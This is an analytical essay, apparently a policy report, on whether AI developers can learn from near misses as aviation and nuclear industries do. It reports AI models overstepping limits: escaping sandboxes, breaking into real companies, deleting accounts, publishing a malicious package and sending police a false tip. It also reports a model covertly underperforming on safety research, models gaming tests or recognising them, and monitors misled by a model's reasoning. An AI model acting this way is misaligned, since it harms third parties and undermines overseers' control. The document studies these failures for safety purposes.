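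In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI capabilities may improve quickly, but organizations take much longer to change how they work, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They think an AI system that misunderstood instructions in a harmful way would do so in minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with an important one. They would rather make society better at limiting damage and recovering from it than try to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. Their approach is close to Wildavsky's preference for many small trials.

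Their argument works best for hospitals, banks and power companies, which can refuse an unproven system. It works less well for the companies that build AI, because they run their newest models before any customer has judged them, and slow adoption by customers offers no protection against a failure at that stage. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, August 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed computer environment meant to contain it.

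Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, object to the question's framing. They think many people wrongly assume that AI is too new for the old ideas about safety to apply. In the industrial disasters they discuss, including Bhopal, Chernobyl and the loss of Challenger, the hazards were well known beforehand, and organizations failed to act for social, economic and political reasons. They reject talk of risk "from AI" because it distracts from how harm arises when people, machines and incentives interact in real systems.

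If people often know about a hazard before it causes an accident, developers can prevent a great deal without waiting for one, which supports acting early. But the evidence for this comes from disasters that investigators studied afterward, often finding that someone had ignored a warning. Such cases cannot show that people will always know about a hazard in advance, particularly with a technology that changes every few months.

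### What OpenAI changed in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was still defending iterative deployment. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods. During limited use inside the company, the model behaved in ways that existing tests had not caught, and often kept looking for a way around restrictions that had stopped earlier models. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions, then restored limited access. The company wrote that the experience had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment".

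This is a good example of the method working, although the final check was weak. OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved and found that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before. But OpenAI had built those safeguards in response to the same kinds of failure. It also reported no serious evasion since restoring access, but that period was only several weeks.

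OpenAI's tone changed over the next few months. On 18 August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited a security incident involving another company, Hugging Face, and early evidence that a coming model might reach OpenAI's highest risk level for cyberattacks. In a September essay, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that AI companies may have to slow down when they can no longer confidently show that their systems are safe, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates* (2026). Three days after that essay, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, wrote for OpenAI that confidence in safety must increasingly set the pace of progress, and promised that the company would slow or stop work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard.

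The clearest change came on 28 September, when OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for successful behaviour. Ideally the documents would be safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI wanted one earlier, before training continued and before anyone outside the company used the model.

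Bu Shuqing's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes the guidelines in more detail. A colleague outside the team that wrote the safety case must write a dissent that looks for holes in it, and the training team must reply in writing. Any one of several senior reviewers can veto the training run. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, training stops automatically. After a serious incident, OpenAI must publish what it found. The written reply could be especially valuable because it leaves a record. The FAA had no record of any answer to the controllers who asked it to move the helicopter route in Washington. But the reviewers with a veto all work for OpenAI, and the company was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them.

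On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human abilities, should become relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the company wants AI laboratories to agree on these limits and on the safeguards required before each increase. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the limits could rise as people become more confident in the safety measures. In *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Landymore (2026) noted drily that such a warning was coming from the head of one of the biggest AI companies.

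OpenAI has therefore kept iterative deployment but added conditions. In 2025 it mainly presented releasing models as a way to gather evidence about safety, though it already tested them before release. By late 2026 it also wanted evidence before training could continue. It has moved towards Google DeepMind's position. Both companies still depend on learning from each model before they build a much stronger one.

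### Required safety and achieved safety

"Ultra-safe" can refer to required safety or achieved safety, which are easy to confuse. Required safety is the level of risk people decide they can accept, while achieved safety is the risk a system actually has. The argument from irreversible failures is only about required safety. Amalberti was describing achieved safety when he called airlines ultra-safe, and he could measure it because airlines do a stable, standardized job millions of times a year.

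Frontier AI looks very different by his criteria:

| | Ultra-safe industry | Pioneering phase | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Changes slowly | Changes with each prototype | Changes with each model |
| Limits on performance | Strict | Few | Few so far |
| Minor failures | Well documented | Common | Common |
| Worst accidents | Rare, at a measured rate | Common | None yet, at an unknown rate |
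| People at risk | Passengers and the public | Mostly the inventors | Possibly everyone |

In most rows, AI resembles the start of Amalberti's life cycle, a stage that was tolerable because the accidents mostly killed the inventors. AI may differ in the last row. If the argument from irreversible failures is correct, AI developers know about as much as the early aircraft builders did, but the possible damage is closer to that of nuclear weapons.

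One of Amalberti's criteria for ultra-safe systems is that operators be interchangeable, and two copies of the same AI model are more interchangeable than any two pilots. But other pilots probably do not share one pilot's dangerous habit, while every copy of a model has the same flaws, so thousands of copies could fail in the same way on the same day. However, a company that finds a flaw can correct every copy at once.

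The advice given to very safe industries would be premature for AI. AI companies still have frequent failures whose causes nobody has investigated, so reporting and investigating incidents should work well for some time. Companies can learn from minor failures because they are common, but the worst possible failures would be too harmful to wait for and learn from afterward.

A requirement can also go unmet for decades, as the slow upgrade of the US nuclear arsenal showed. OpenAI acknowledges a similar gap in its September guidelines. It calls safety cases a goal and says they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

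Developers can avoid the gap if their models are too weak to cause a catastrophe. Shah and colleagues call this an inability argument. It is the simplest kind of safety case, because a company only has to test what a model can do, not show what it would do. In 2025 they thought the argument suited existing models but might soon stop applying. OpenAI has since given its Astra models its top rating for cyber capability, so the argument no longer applies to cyber risks. Limiting how capable AI may become would preserve it in other areas. Like the military's practice of storing nuclear material separately from its bombs, such a limit would put the hazard out of reach but make the technology less useful.

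### Do small failures share causes with large ones?

If AI cannot meet the requirement for ultra-safe performance by staying weak, developers have to learn from failures that are not catastrophic. How much they can learn depends first on whether these failures have the same causes as catastrophes. Slips on the stairs of a chemical plant reveal nothing about the risk of a fire, but a burst tyre on Concorde showed that tyre debris could pierce a fuel tank.

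Most recorded AI failures are probably more like the slips. Grey and Segerie mention a public database of more than 1,000 cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, including car crashes, leaks of personal data and unfair decisions about job applicants. Halving the number of such cases would not necessarily make it harder for someone to build a biological weapon with an AI system's help.

Shah and colleagues divide the dangers of AI into four kinds. In misuse, a person deliberately uses AI to do harm. In misalignment, the AI system knowingly does something its developer did not intend. Mistakes are harms that the system did not foresee, and structural risks arise when many people and systems interact, with no single one at fault. A false answer about history is a mistake, so developers can correct thousands of such answers and still learn little about whether a model would help a terrorist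 (misuse) or resist being switched off (misalignment).

The failures OpenAI described in July are more informative. A model that gets around a restriction to finish a harmless task is using an ability it would also need to escape human control. If escape is a real path to catastrophe, the event is a precursor in the strict sense. Training helped with one fairly ordinary cause, forgetting instructions during long tasks. The same lapse could do far more damage if the model were managing a power grid.

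Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that the cause of a catastrophe may be absent from every smaller failure before it. A model that cannot survive outside its developer's computers has little reason to try to leave them, so its behaviour is weak evidence of what a more capable model would do. Concorde's history partly supports this argument, because the early tyre bursts did not show how the tank would rupture in 2000.

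Engineers can also apply a lesson to a system it does not fit. Kroll and colleagues describe how Boeing used the good record of a control system in a military tanker as evidence that a similar one would be safe in the 737 MAX. The two versions differed in important ways, Boeing did not tell pilots about the differences, and fatal crashes followed. AI companies do something similar whenever they rely on a safeguard that worked with the previous model. They can reduce the danger by retesting each safeguard on the new model, which OpenAI and Google DeepMind both say is necessary.

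Small failures are most useful when someone can explain how the same cause would lead to a catastrophe. That requires a theory of how the catastrophe would unfold, and AI researchers disagree about this far more than nuclear engineers disagree about how a reactor melts down.

### Does severity rise gradually?

Even if the causes are the same, a warning is useful only if it comes before the catastrophe. Suppose the worst failure of today's model would do $1 million of damage, and each new model could do ten times as much damage as the last. The seventh new model could do $10 trillion of damage, and the six before it would each give developers a chance to find and correct the problem. If each model could do 1,000 times as much damage as the last, the third could exceed $10 trillion, and developers would have only two chances.

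Shah and colleagues expect something closer to the first case. They assume that AI's general abilities will not jump suddenly as long as the computing power and research effort behind them grow fairly steadily. They call this approximate continuity and admit that their approach depends on it. They write that if developers went in one step from today's chatbots to a system that could replace all human work, a major unforeseen problem would very probably appear.

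But their assumption doesn't limit how fast AI progresses in calendar time. If AI systems take over AI research, the seven models could all arrive within a few months. In the passage of his essay posted on OpenAI's forum as *Jakub Pachocki, Chief Scientist at OpenAI*, Pachocki wrote that the next few years could bring capability jumps at least as large as the recent ones, with AI systems increasingly driving their own development.

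Investigators need time as well as warnings. The NTSB took about a year to investigate the Washington collision. During an AI investigation of that length, two new models would come out if releases were six months apart, and twelve if they were monthly. AI companies can investigate some failures much faster, because they have full records of what a model did and can run it again, but they also have to test the fix.

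Developers can respond by slowing down. Landymore reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. By the rule of three, 14 days without a failure would only rule out a rate above about one every five days. If 1,000 copies of the model worked for those 14 days and failed independently, the limit would be about one failure per 4,700 days of work by a single copy. That much testing is enough to catch common problems, but it would probably miss a flaw that appears only in unusual situations.

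Severity can also jump when a model's abilities stay the same. A company that gives a model access to a bank's payment system, or runs a million copies instead of ten, immediately raises the possible damage. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly point out that people make these decisions and can make them slowly. OpenAI's July case supports this point, because limited internal use kept the failures small enough to study. The sandbox escape reported in August is evidence against it, because a model that escapes gains access that nobody chose to give it.

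### Would a capable system behave differently when the stakes are high?

In every industry discussed so far, parts such as pumps behave the same way whether or not they are being tested. Grey and Segerie, however, describe AI systems that might appear to share their developers' aims during training and reveal different priorities once they are capable enough to act on them. Developers would then get no warning from small failures, because the system would avoid them until it could succeed at something large.

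Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model would seriously misbehave if it could get away with it, and runs ten tests to check. If a misbehaving model took the tests for real, it would have a 50% chance of misbehaving in each one, and so about a one-in-1,000 chance of passing all ten. A well-behaved model would always pass. Ten clean results would then lower the company's estimate from 10% to about one in 9,000. But if a misbehaving model would recognise every test, it would also pass all ten, and the estimate should stay at 10%. The company can't tell from the results which of these situations it is in, and 1,000 more tests of the same kind would not help.

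Developers take this worry seriously. According to Bu, OpenAI's September guidelines call for tracking whether models notice they are being tested and change their behaviour.

Volkswagen caused a version of this problem by programming some of its diesel cars to reduce their emissions when the software detected a laboratory test. Researchers noticed the difference when they measured the cars on ordinary roads. AI companies can also watch how their models behave in real work, which is how OpenAI found its July failures. But a car that pollutes for a few days does little harm, whereas nobody can safely let an AI system try to take control to see whether it would.

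The best reason to expect some warning is that deception takes skill. If abilities grow gradually, the first models that try to hide their aims should do it badly, and some of them should get caught. Developers would then know about the danger for years, or at least for several models, before anyone built one that could hide its aims successfully. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that developers might respond by training away the visible signs. Shah and colleagues also warn that if developers use a monitor's alarms to train a model, it may learn to hide the bad behaviour instead of giving it up. An early warning is therefore useful only if developers look for the cause rather than just training until the alarms stop.

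Developers can also test their safeguards without knowing a model's goals. In what Shah and colleagues call a control evaluation, a team instructs or retrains a model to try as hard as it can to carry out a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task, and the company checks whether its monitors and access limits stop the model. Because the team makes the model attack, the result doesn't depend on whether the model behaves well in ordinary tests. Sandia's engineers did something similar when they burned parts of nuclear weapons to see what would fail.

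The test still depends on the attacking model trying as hard, and being as clever, as one acting on its own aims. Many of the monitors are also AI systems and might share the fault they are supposed to detect. Shah and colleagues say that a safety case has to allow for monitors that choose not to report what they see. A company that multiplied the failure rates of two such monitors would be wrongly assuming that they fail independently, like an engineer who assumed that the two generators at a coastal power plant could not flood together.

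## The AI incidents of 2026 as near misses

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies discovered that their models had broken into real organizations' computers during tests. The damage was small, but nobody had asked the models to attack real targets. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published enough about its cases for an outsider to try scoring one of them as a reactor analyst would.

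### Four tests that reached real companies

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Anthropic began checking its own tests two days later. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three break-ins, and Anthropic found a fourth in August.

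All four happened in the same kind of exercise. To measure how well a model can hack, testers invent a company, hide a piece of secret data on one of its simulated machines and ask the model to retrieve it. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access. This was wrong, because Anthropic had misunderstood the set-up used by Irregular, the company that built the tests, and the connection was open. The instructions also set no limits on where a model could look. In September Anthropic published a longer study, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers these cases:

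| Model | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Made its own target unreachable by mistake, then broke into an outside organization's machine | It used up its computing allowance |
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company with almost the same name as the invented one; in one run, copied user data and deleted an account | In that run, the company's system stopped responding |
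| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the site that supplies most Python software, and entered a security company's database | Time ran out |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | The model stopped after concluding that the target was real |

In at least three of the four cases, the model started looking elsewhere after failing to reach or solve its intended target. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon the task, but another faulty setting prevented it from doing so.

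Anthropic first checked 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Six of them, about one in 23,500, had led to a break-in. Four of the six were runs of the same test, in which Opus 4.7 mistook the same real company for the test's invented one, so they are closer to one event than to four. This first check missed some records, including the Opus 4.6 case, which happened in January and went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. The two affected organizations that it had reached by the end of July had noticed nothing.

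Other testers had similar cases. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave several models a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately turned on. It found that models had acted against real people or organizations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed a break-in by one of its models during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three companies.

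### Anthropic's change of mind

In July, Anthropic judged that its three cases were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. It had told the models they were in a simulation, and their written reasoning was mostly consistent with believing this. In September, the company withdrew that judgement, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based only on what the model said.

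The new evidence came from experiments that crash investigators cannot run. Anthropic could restart a model from any point in the record, change one detail and see whether the model still did the same thing. It also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of each action without the rest of the record. The copies classified 79% of the results as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning contained a clear statement of this for only about 1%.

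Anthropic also interrupted replays of the run to ask the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Just after settling on its plan, the model answered yes up to 88% of the time. By the time it published the package, it almost never did. In another experiment, researchers added signs that the target was real. The model then mentioned this possibility more often, with the share of replays rising from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45% of replays, about as often as before. It abandoned its original route in every replay only when the record stated outright that the host was live on the public internet.

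Anthropic concluded that the models were biased in their reasoning, interpreting evidence in whatever way let them continue, and reckless, willing to pursue the task even when that could cause harm.

In July Anthropic had pointed out, as a hopeful sign, that its newest model stopped by itself when it recognised a real target. But when researchers in these experiments restarted the model from the point where it had stopped, it backed away in only about one replay in 18, so the original outcome was probably lucky. Dillon and Tinsley would expect people to interpret a near miss much as Anthropic first did.

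AI models graded most of the answers in these experiments, so the differences between conditions are more reliable than the exact percentages. The evidence comes from Anthropic, which made the models, but the company has signed an agreement for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, to investigate the four cases independently.

### Scoring the Mythos 5 case

A reactor analyst gives each safeguard that failed a failure probability of 1 and looks up the usual failure rates of the rest. For the Mythos 5 case, the first half of this is fairly easy:

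| Safeguard | What happened |
|---|---|
| Sealed test environment | Failed, because the internet connection was open |
| Instructions on permitted targets | Missing |
| Filters that block hacking | Off, because the test measured hacking ability |
| Live monitoring | Missing |
| The model's training | Failed to stop it from attacking real systems |
| PyPI's checks on new accounts | Delayed the model for about 1,300 actions |
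| PyPI's removal of malicious packages | Worked within an hour |
| Time limit | Ended the run while the model was preparing a second package |

Two of the three safeguards that still worked belonged to PyPI, which was not involved in the test. Fifteen outside machines installed the package before PyPI removed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them. One of these machines leaked the credentials that the model then used.

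An analyst next has to choose which accident's probability to estimate. For a malicious package to reach ordinary businesses, PyPI would have had to leave it up for longer, and somebody other than a security company would have had to install it. None of the 15 installations was by an ordinary user. If each was an independent draw, the exact form of the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 18% on ordinary users' share of installations. That limit is crude, because the package's name came from the invented company's instructions and few other people had a reason to want it. The analyst could improve the estimate by using PyPI's records to find out how long such packages usually stay up and who installs them.

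Much more would have had to go wrong for people to lose control of the model permanently. The model would probably have needed an aim beyond the exercise and a way to keep running after the test ended and after people noticed. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had such an aim, worked with other copies of itself or tried to avoid oversight. The tests also ran on equipment with no access to the company's sensitive internal systems.

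The calculation stops here because nobody knows how many of those further steps there are or how likely each one is. If there were five and each had a one-in-ten chance, the score would be 1 in 100,000, too low for the NRC to call the event important. If each had a one-in-two chance, the score would be 1 in 32, high enough to report to Congress. AI researchers have no agreed account of how a model with stolen credentials would escape human control, so an analyst has no good reason to prefer one score to the other.

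The model's own restraint is also hard to score, because it doesn't have a stable failure rate. Anthropic replayed the run with a reminder of which systems were within the task. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but 40% of the time when it came three steps earlier. A pump's failure rate also varies with conditions, but engineers know most of the ones that matter and can test the pump under them.

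An analyst also cannot simply multiply the failure rates of the AI safeguards, because the same bad argument got past two of them. Anthropic ran the Mythos 5 record through a monitor that reviews models' work afterwards and is partly a Claude model. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions because it accepted the model's argument that nothing was real. When researchers removed the model's reasoning from the record, the monitor flagged about 50%.

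Companies therefore have to make their case in words. Anthropic (2025), for example, argued that its summer 2025 models did not pose "a significant risk" of acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Outsiders can look for flaws in such an argument, but they cannot tell whether "significant" means one in 100 or one in 10,000.

### Configuration errors or precursors?

Some observers see the break-ins mainly as ordinary security failures. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, a post for the security company Sophos, McKerchar drew the same lesson from them as from the Hugging Face case, which he had called more a containment story than an attacker story. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* also stressed that no model had decided to break out. Anthropic agrees that its four cases would not have happened if the tests had been sealed off as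 intended.

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) take the Hugging Face case as a sign that fears about uncontrolled models are no longer hypothetical. They argue that AI companies are drifting towards disaster under the same pressures that preceded the Challenger, Three Mile Island and 737 MAX accidents. But they chose those accidents because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they acknowledge that the accidents cannot show how often such drift ends in failure.

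A configuration error explains only some of the incidents. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and Mythos 5 still overstepped in about a fifth of its runs. According to The Record, the institute said its design choices enabled this "to some degree", but the behaviour was more severe than it had anticipated. At OpenAI, the models got out of an environment that was supposed to be closed.

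Milder versions also turned up outside hacking tests. In October Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described models that exploited a basic software flaw, got around limits on access to data and submitted sensitive forms on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. Anthropic considered the impact minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the break-ins. It described most of the behaviour as "persistence", meaning that a model works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task.

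On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 used a web form to send the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The model was making up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out when it came to a page about the case. It wrote that it might have seen someone who matched the description, although the site gave no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms.

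The tip system marked the message as spam and never forwarded it. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police first heard about it when Anthropic notified them that October, more than 11 weeks later. The police called the delay unacceptable. A rule against submitting forms would prevent an exact repeat, but no list of forbidden actions can cover everything a model might find on a random website.

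The configuration view is right that closing the connection is the quickest fix, because it is easier and more certain than changing how a model reasons. But a company that did only this would still have a model that explains away evidence in order to finish its work. That is a precursor of a serious accident in the ordinary sense, since such a model could attack a hospital's computers while reasoning that they were part of an exercise. Calling the break-ins precursors of permanent loss of control also requires assuming that a later model would pursue aims of its own, and these cases provide no evidence for that.

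Anthropic emphasises that neither fault was new. Its earlier documents described one model that justified price-fixing in a simulated business and another that searched for users' credentials. The company therefore had milder warnings on record, as the FAA did in Washington. Barkett and colleagues advise companies to investigate each odd behaviour instead of classing it as a known risk, which is good advice here.

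### Near misses made on purpose

After the incidents, Anthropic built simulations to produce more such incidents safely, much as Sandia had done with weapon parts. In one, models could solve a hacking exercise only by going outside the permitted systems, onto a simulated internet. Another gave models coding tasks they could not finish without testing or breaking the limits of their sandbox. A third copied parts of the attack on Hugging Face.

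| Model | Severe harm in the hacking exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox | Attacked the simulated Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes how researchers deliberately made a model worse by training it on 80 real training tasks in which it could earn rewards by cheating. The model became willing to do potentially harmful things for a high score. In the simplified copy of the Hugging Face attack, a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to cheat carried out the attack in 38% of runs.

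Researchers ran some of the same simulations on the model from before this training, and it misbehaved less. The main advantage of a deliberate near miss is that researchers can change one thing at a time, whereas real incidents involve different models, tasks and mistakes. The result shows that rewarding cheating can produce this kind of behaviour, but not that cheating caused the break-ins. Anthropic found no definite root cause for the biased reasoning in Mythos 5.

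Deliberate near misses can also make a vague worry specific enough to measure. In other tests, Anthropic has checked whether models would alter records, hide a code change or steer a human coworker. Its researchers call such cases "concrete anchor points", because developers who have seen one can count similar failures and design a safeguard against them.

But the percentages cannot be used as accident rates. The software that runs the hacking exercise is designed to provoke misbehaviour, and nobody knows how often a model doing real work gets an impossible task with unclear limits. If that happened once in 100,000 jobs, a model that caused severe harm in a third of such cases would do so about once in 300,000 jobs. If it happened once in 100 jobs, the rate would be about once in 300.

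Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test, which can make them look safer or more dangerous than they are. Anthropic's older tests gave models a chance to commit blackmail or attempt a murder. Willison quotes the company's explanation for not publishing Haiku 4.5's full results. The model had often written that it was in a test, so Anthropic did not trust the results to represent its behaviour in a real emergency, where it might act less safely.

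In the new hacking exercise, models took severely harmful actions only when their reasoning described the systems, or the people on them, as fake. The models were right, so the exercise may overstate how dangerous they are. A company therefore can't fix the problem by assuming that its tests always err in the same direction.

### Do the corrections reach the cause?

Anthropic's first corrections changed the conditions in which its models are tested. It admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It added software that blocks attempts to leave a test, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked partners that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards to close the internet connection by default, check the connection before each evaluation and confirm that the task is solvable.

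The partners should also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which still applies if somebody has left the connection open. The statement "You do not have internet access" can be false, as it was in the four cases.

According to Anthropic, the new blocking software reliably catches the behaviour in the incidents, but the company built it with those incidents in mind, so safeguards designed for other purposes provide a fairer test. The filters that stop customers from using Claude for hacking would have blocked the three cases that Anthropic studied in depth. Another filter, which stops Claude from taking dangerous actions while it writes software, would have denied 66% of the actions in the Mythos 5 case and 55% in the Opus 4.7 case. In the third case it would have denied only 7%, possibly because the attack looked so much like a normal exercise.

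Changing the model itself is harder, because training can improve a test score without changing much else. In *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026), training older Claude models on cases similar to a test of fictional dilemmas improved their score on that test but not on separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas was less direct, but it carried over and cut misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reported Anthropic's claim that its newer models no longer show the misbehaviour found in its blackmail tests. Kutasov's results are a good reason to ask which tests support this claim.

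There is similar evidence on biased reasoning. Anthropic took a half-trained version of Mythos 5 and gave one copy more tasks that teach a model when to stop. Some of these tasks are impossible, and the model earns a reward on them only by accepting failure. On a scale from 1 (best) to 10, the copy averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the Mythos 5 that Anthropic released. The comparison used only 12 scenarios, but both versions came from the same half-trained model, so the extra training is a likely explanation for the difference.

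Newer models also scored better, with averages of about 1.7 for Opus 5 and 1.6 for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had not been closely tracking biased reasoning while it trained them, which suggests the improvement came from broader changes and not from practice on the test. The improvement was uneven, though. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the sandbox in the simulated coding tasks but still caused severe harm in a third of the hacking exercises. Anthropic suspects, but has not confirmed, that the models' records in the coding tasks differ mainly because of cheating they learned in training.

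Some failures are less noticeable than a break-in. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research and about 16% when OpenAI presented it as capabilities research. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the problem, and the company did not find the exact cause.

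A person reading one piece of the model's work could not have seen that gap. If the items were independent, a company would need about 490 of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting it. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) argues that plausible failures like this are more dangerous than obvious ones, because people get used to them before recognising them as hazards. The paper offers a framework and no new measurements, but OpenAI's result fits it well. The result is particularly awkward for a company that uses its models to help test whether other models are safe.

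### Warnings that changed decisions

Several warnings did lead companies to discard or delay work. In February Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model began writing notes to an imaginary reviewer, apparently to earn a better score. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. After the break-ins it paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) observed that Anthropic and OpenAI were slowing or pausing some work but neither was stopping.

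OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had shelved the model because it fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The company found the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra before the public could use it, although outsiders cannot tell what would have happened if OpenAI had released it.

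In October Anthropic switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch the behaviour it had just reported. Testing a model without the internet reveals less about what it would do with access, but the ban prevents a repeat of the police tip even if the people writing the instructions forget to rule it out.

Anthropic also had a warning about Mythos 5 before its release and did not act on it. It had trained two versions, one with early examples of the tasks that teach a model when to stop and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the range Anthropic had seen between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, so the company chose it.

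Anthropic now calls leaving out those tasks a mistake and says it will not accept such a compromise with more powerful models. Unlike an airline with too few accidents to learn from, Anthropic could have produced more evidence by training and testing more copies of each version before choosing one, though this would have taken more time and computing power.

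## Rules for reporting AI incidents and near misses

Most of what the public knows about the break-ins of 2026 comes from companies that chose to publish it. California law already required AI developers to report serious incidents, but a state official said the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models did not qualify. New York and the European Union have written similar rules. All three sets of rules mainly cover reports of harm, so they would miss most precursors of the kind that airlines and nuclear regulators learn from.

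### What counts as a reportable incident

California's law, SB 53, applies to companies that train the largest AI models. Its text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three of them require harm:

- Somebody gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves), or copies or changes them, and this results in death or injury.
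- A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm. The law calls a risk catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage to property.
- A developer loses control of a model, "causing death or bodily injury".

The fourth kind of incident is a model using "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". The developer must report this even if it causes no harm, unless the deception happened during a test designed to provoke it.

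The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same four-part definition. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The EU's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents", and developers of the most capable general-purpose models can sign a code of practice that explains how to comply. The code (artificialintelligenceact.eu) sets deadlines for reporting serious disruption of critical infrastructure, serious cybersecurity breaches, deaths, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to health, property or the environment.

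The code also defines a near miss, as "a situation in which a serious incident could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". But companies have to report near misses only after a serious incident that seems connected to them, and they can leave them out of the first report. The EU's AI Office would therefore learn about near misses after a serious incident, just as the investigators in Washington got their count of close encounters after the collision.

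| | California | New York | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable without harm | Deception of the developer that shows a higher catastrophic risk | Same as California | Possibly a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the kind of incident |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, in some cases, national authorities |
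| What officials must publish or pass on | Anonymized yearly summary for lawmakers and the governor, from 2027 | Similar summary with recommendations, from 2028 | Nothing specified |

The deadlines start only when a company discovers the incident or its model's part in it. Anthropic took about seven months to notice one of its four break-ins, and such a deadline would not have made it look sooner. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for identifying incidents but leaves the details to them. The EU code is more demanding, because signatories agree to check police reports, the media and incident databases, and to tell users and other companies how to report a problem.

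### One harmless event under three sets of rules

Suppose a haulage company asks an AI agent to delete old records from its live booking system. The agent cannot open one folder, finds an administrator's password in a forgotten file and uses it without permission. It deletes the right records and nothing breaks. A week later the company notices the login and tells the model's developer.

SB 53 would not require the developer to report this. Nobody died or was injured, which rules out the first three kinds of incident. The fourth does not apply because the agent got around the haulage company's controls, not the developer's, and did not deceive the developer.

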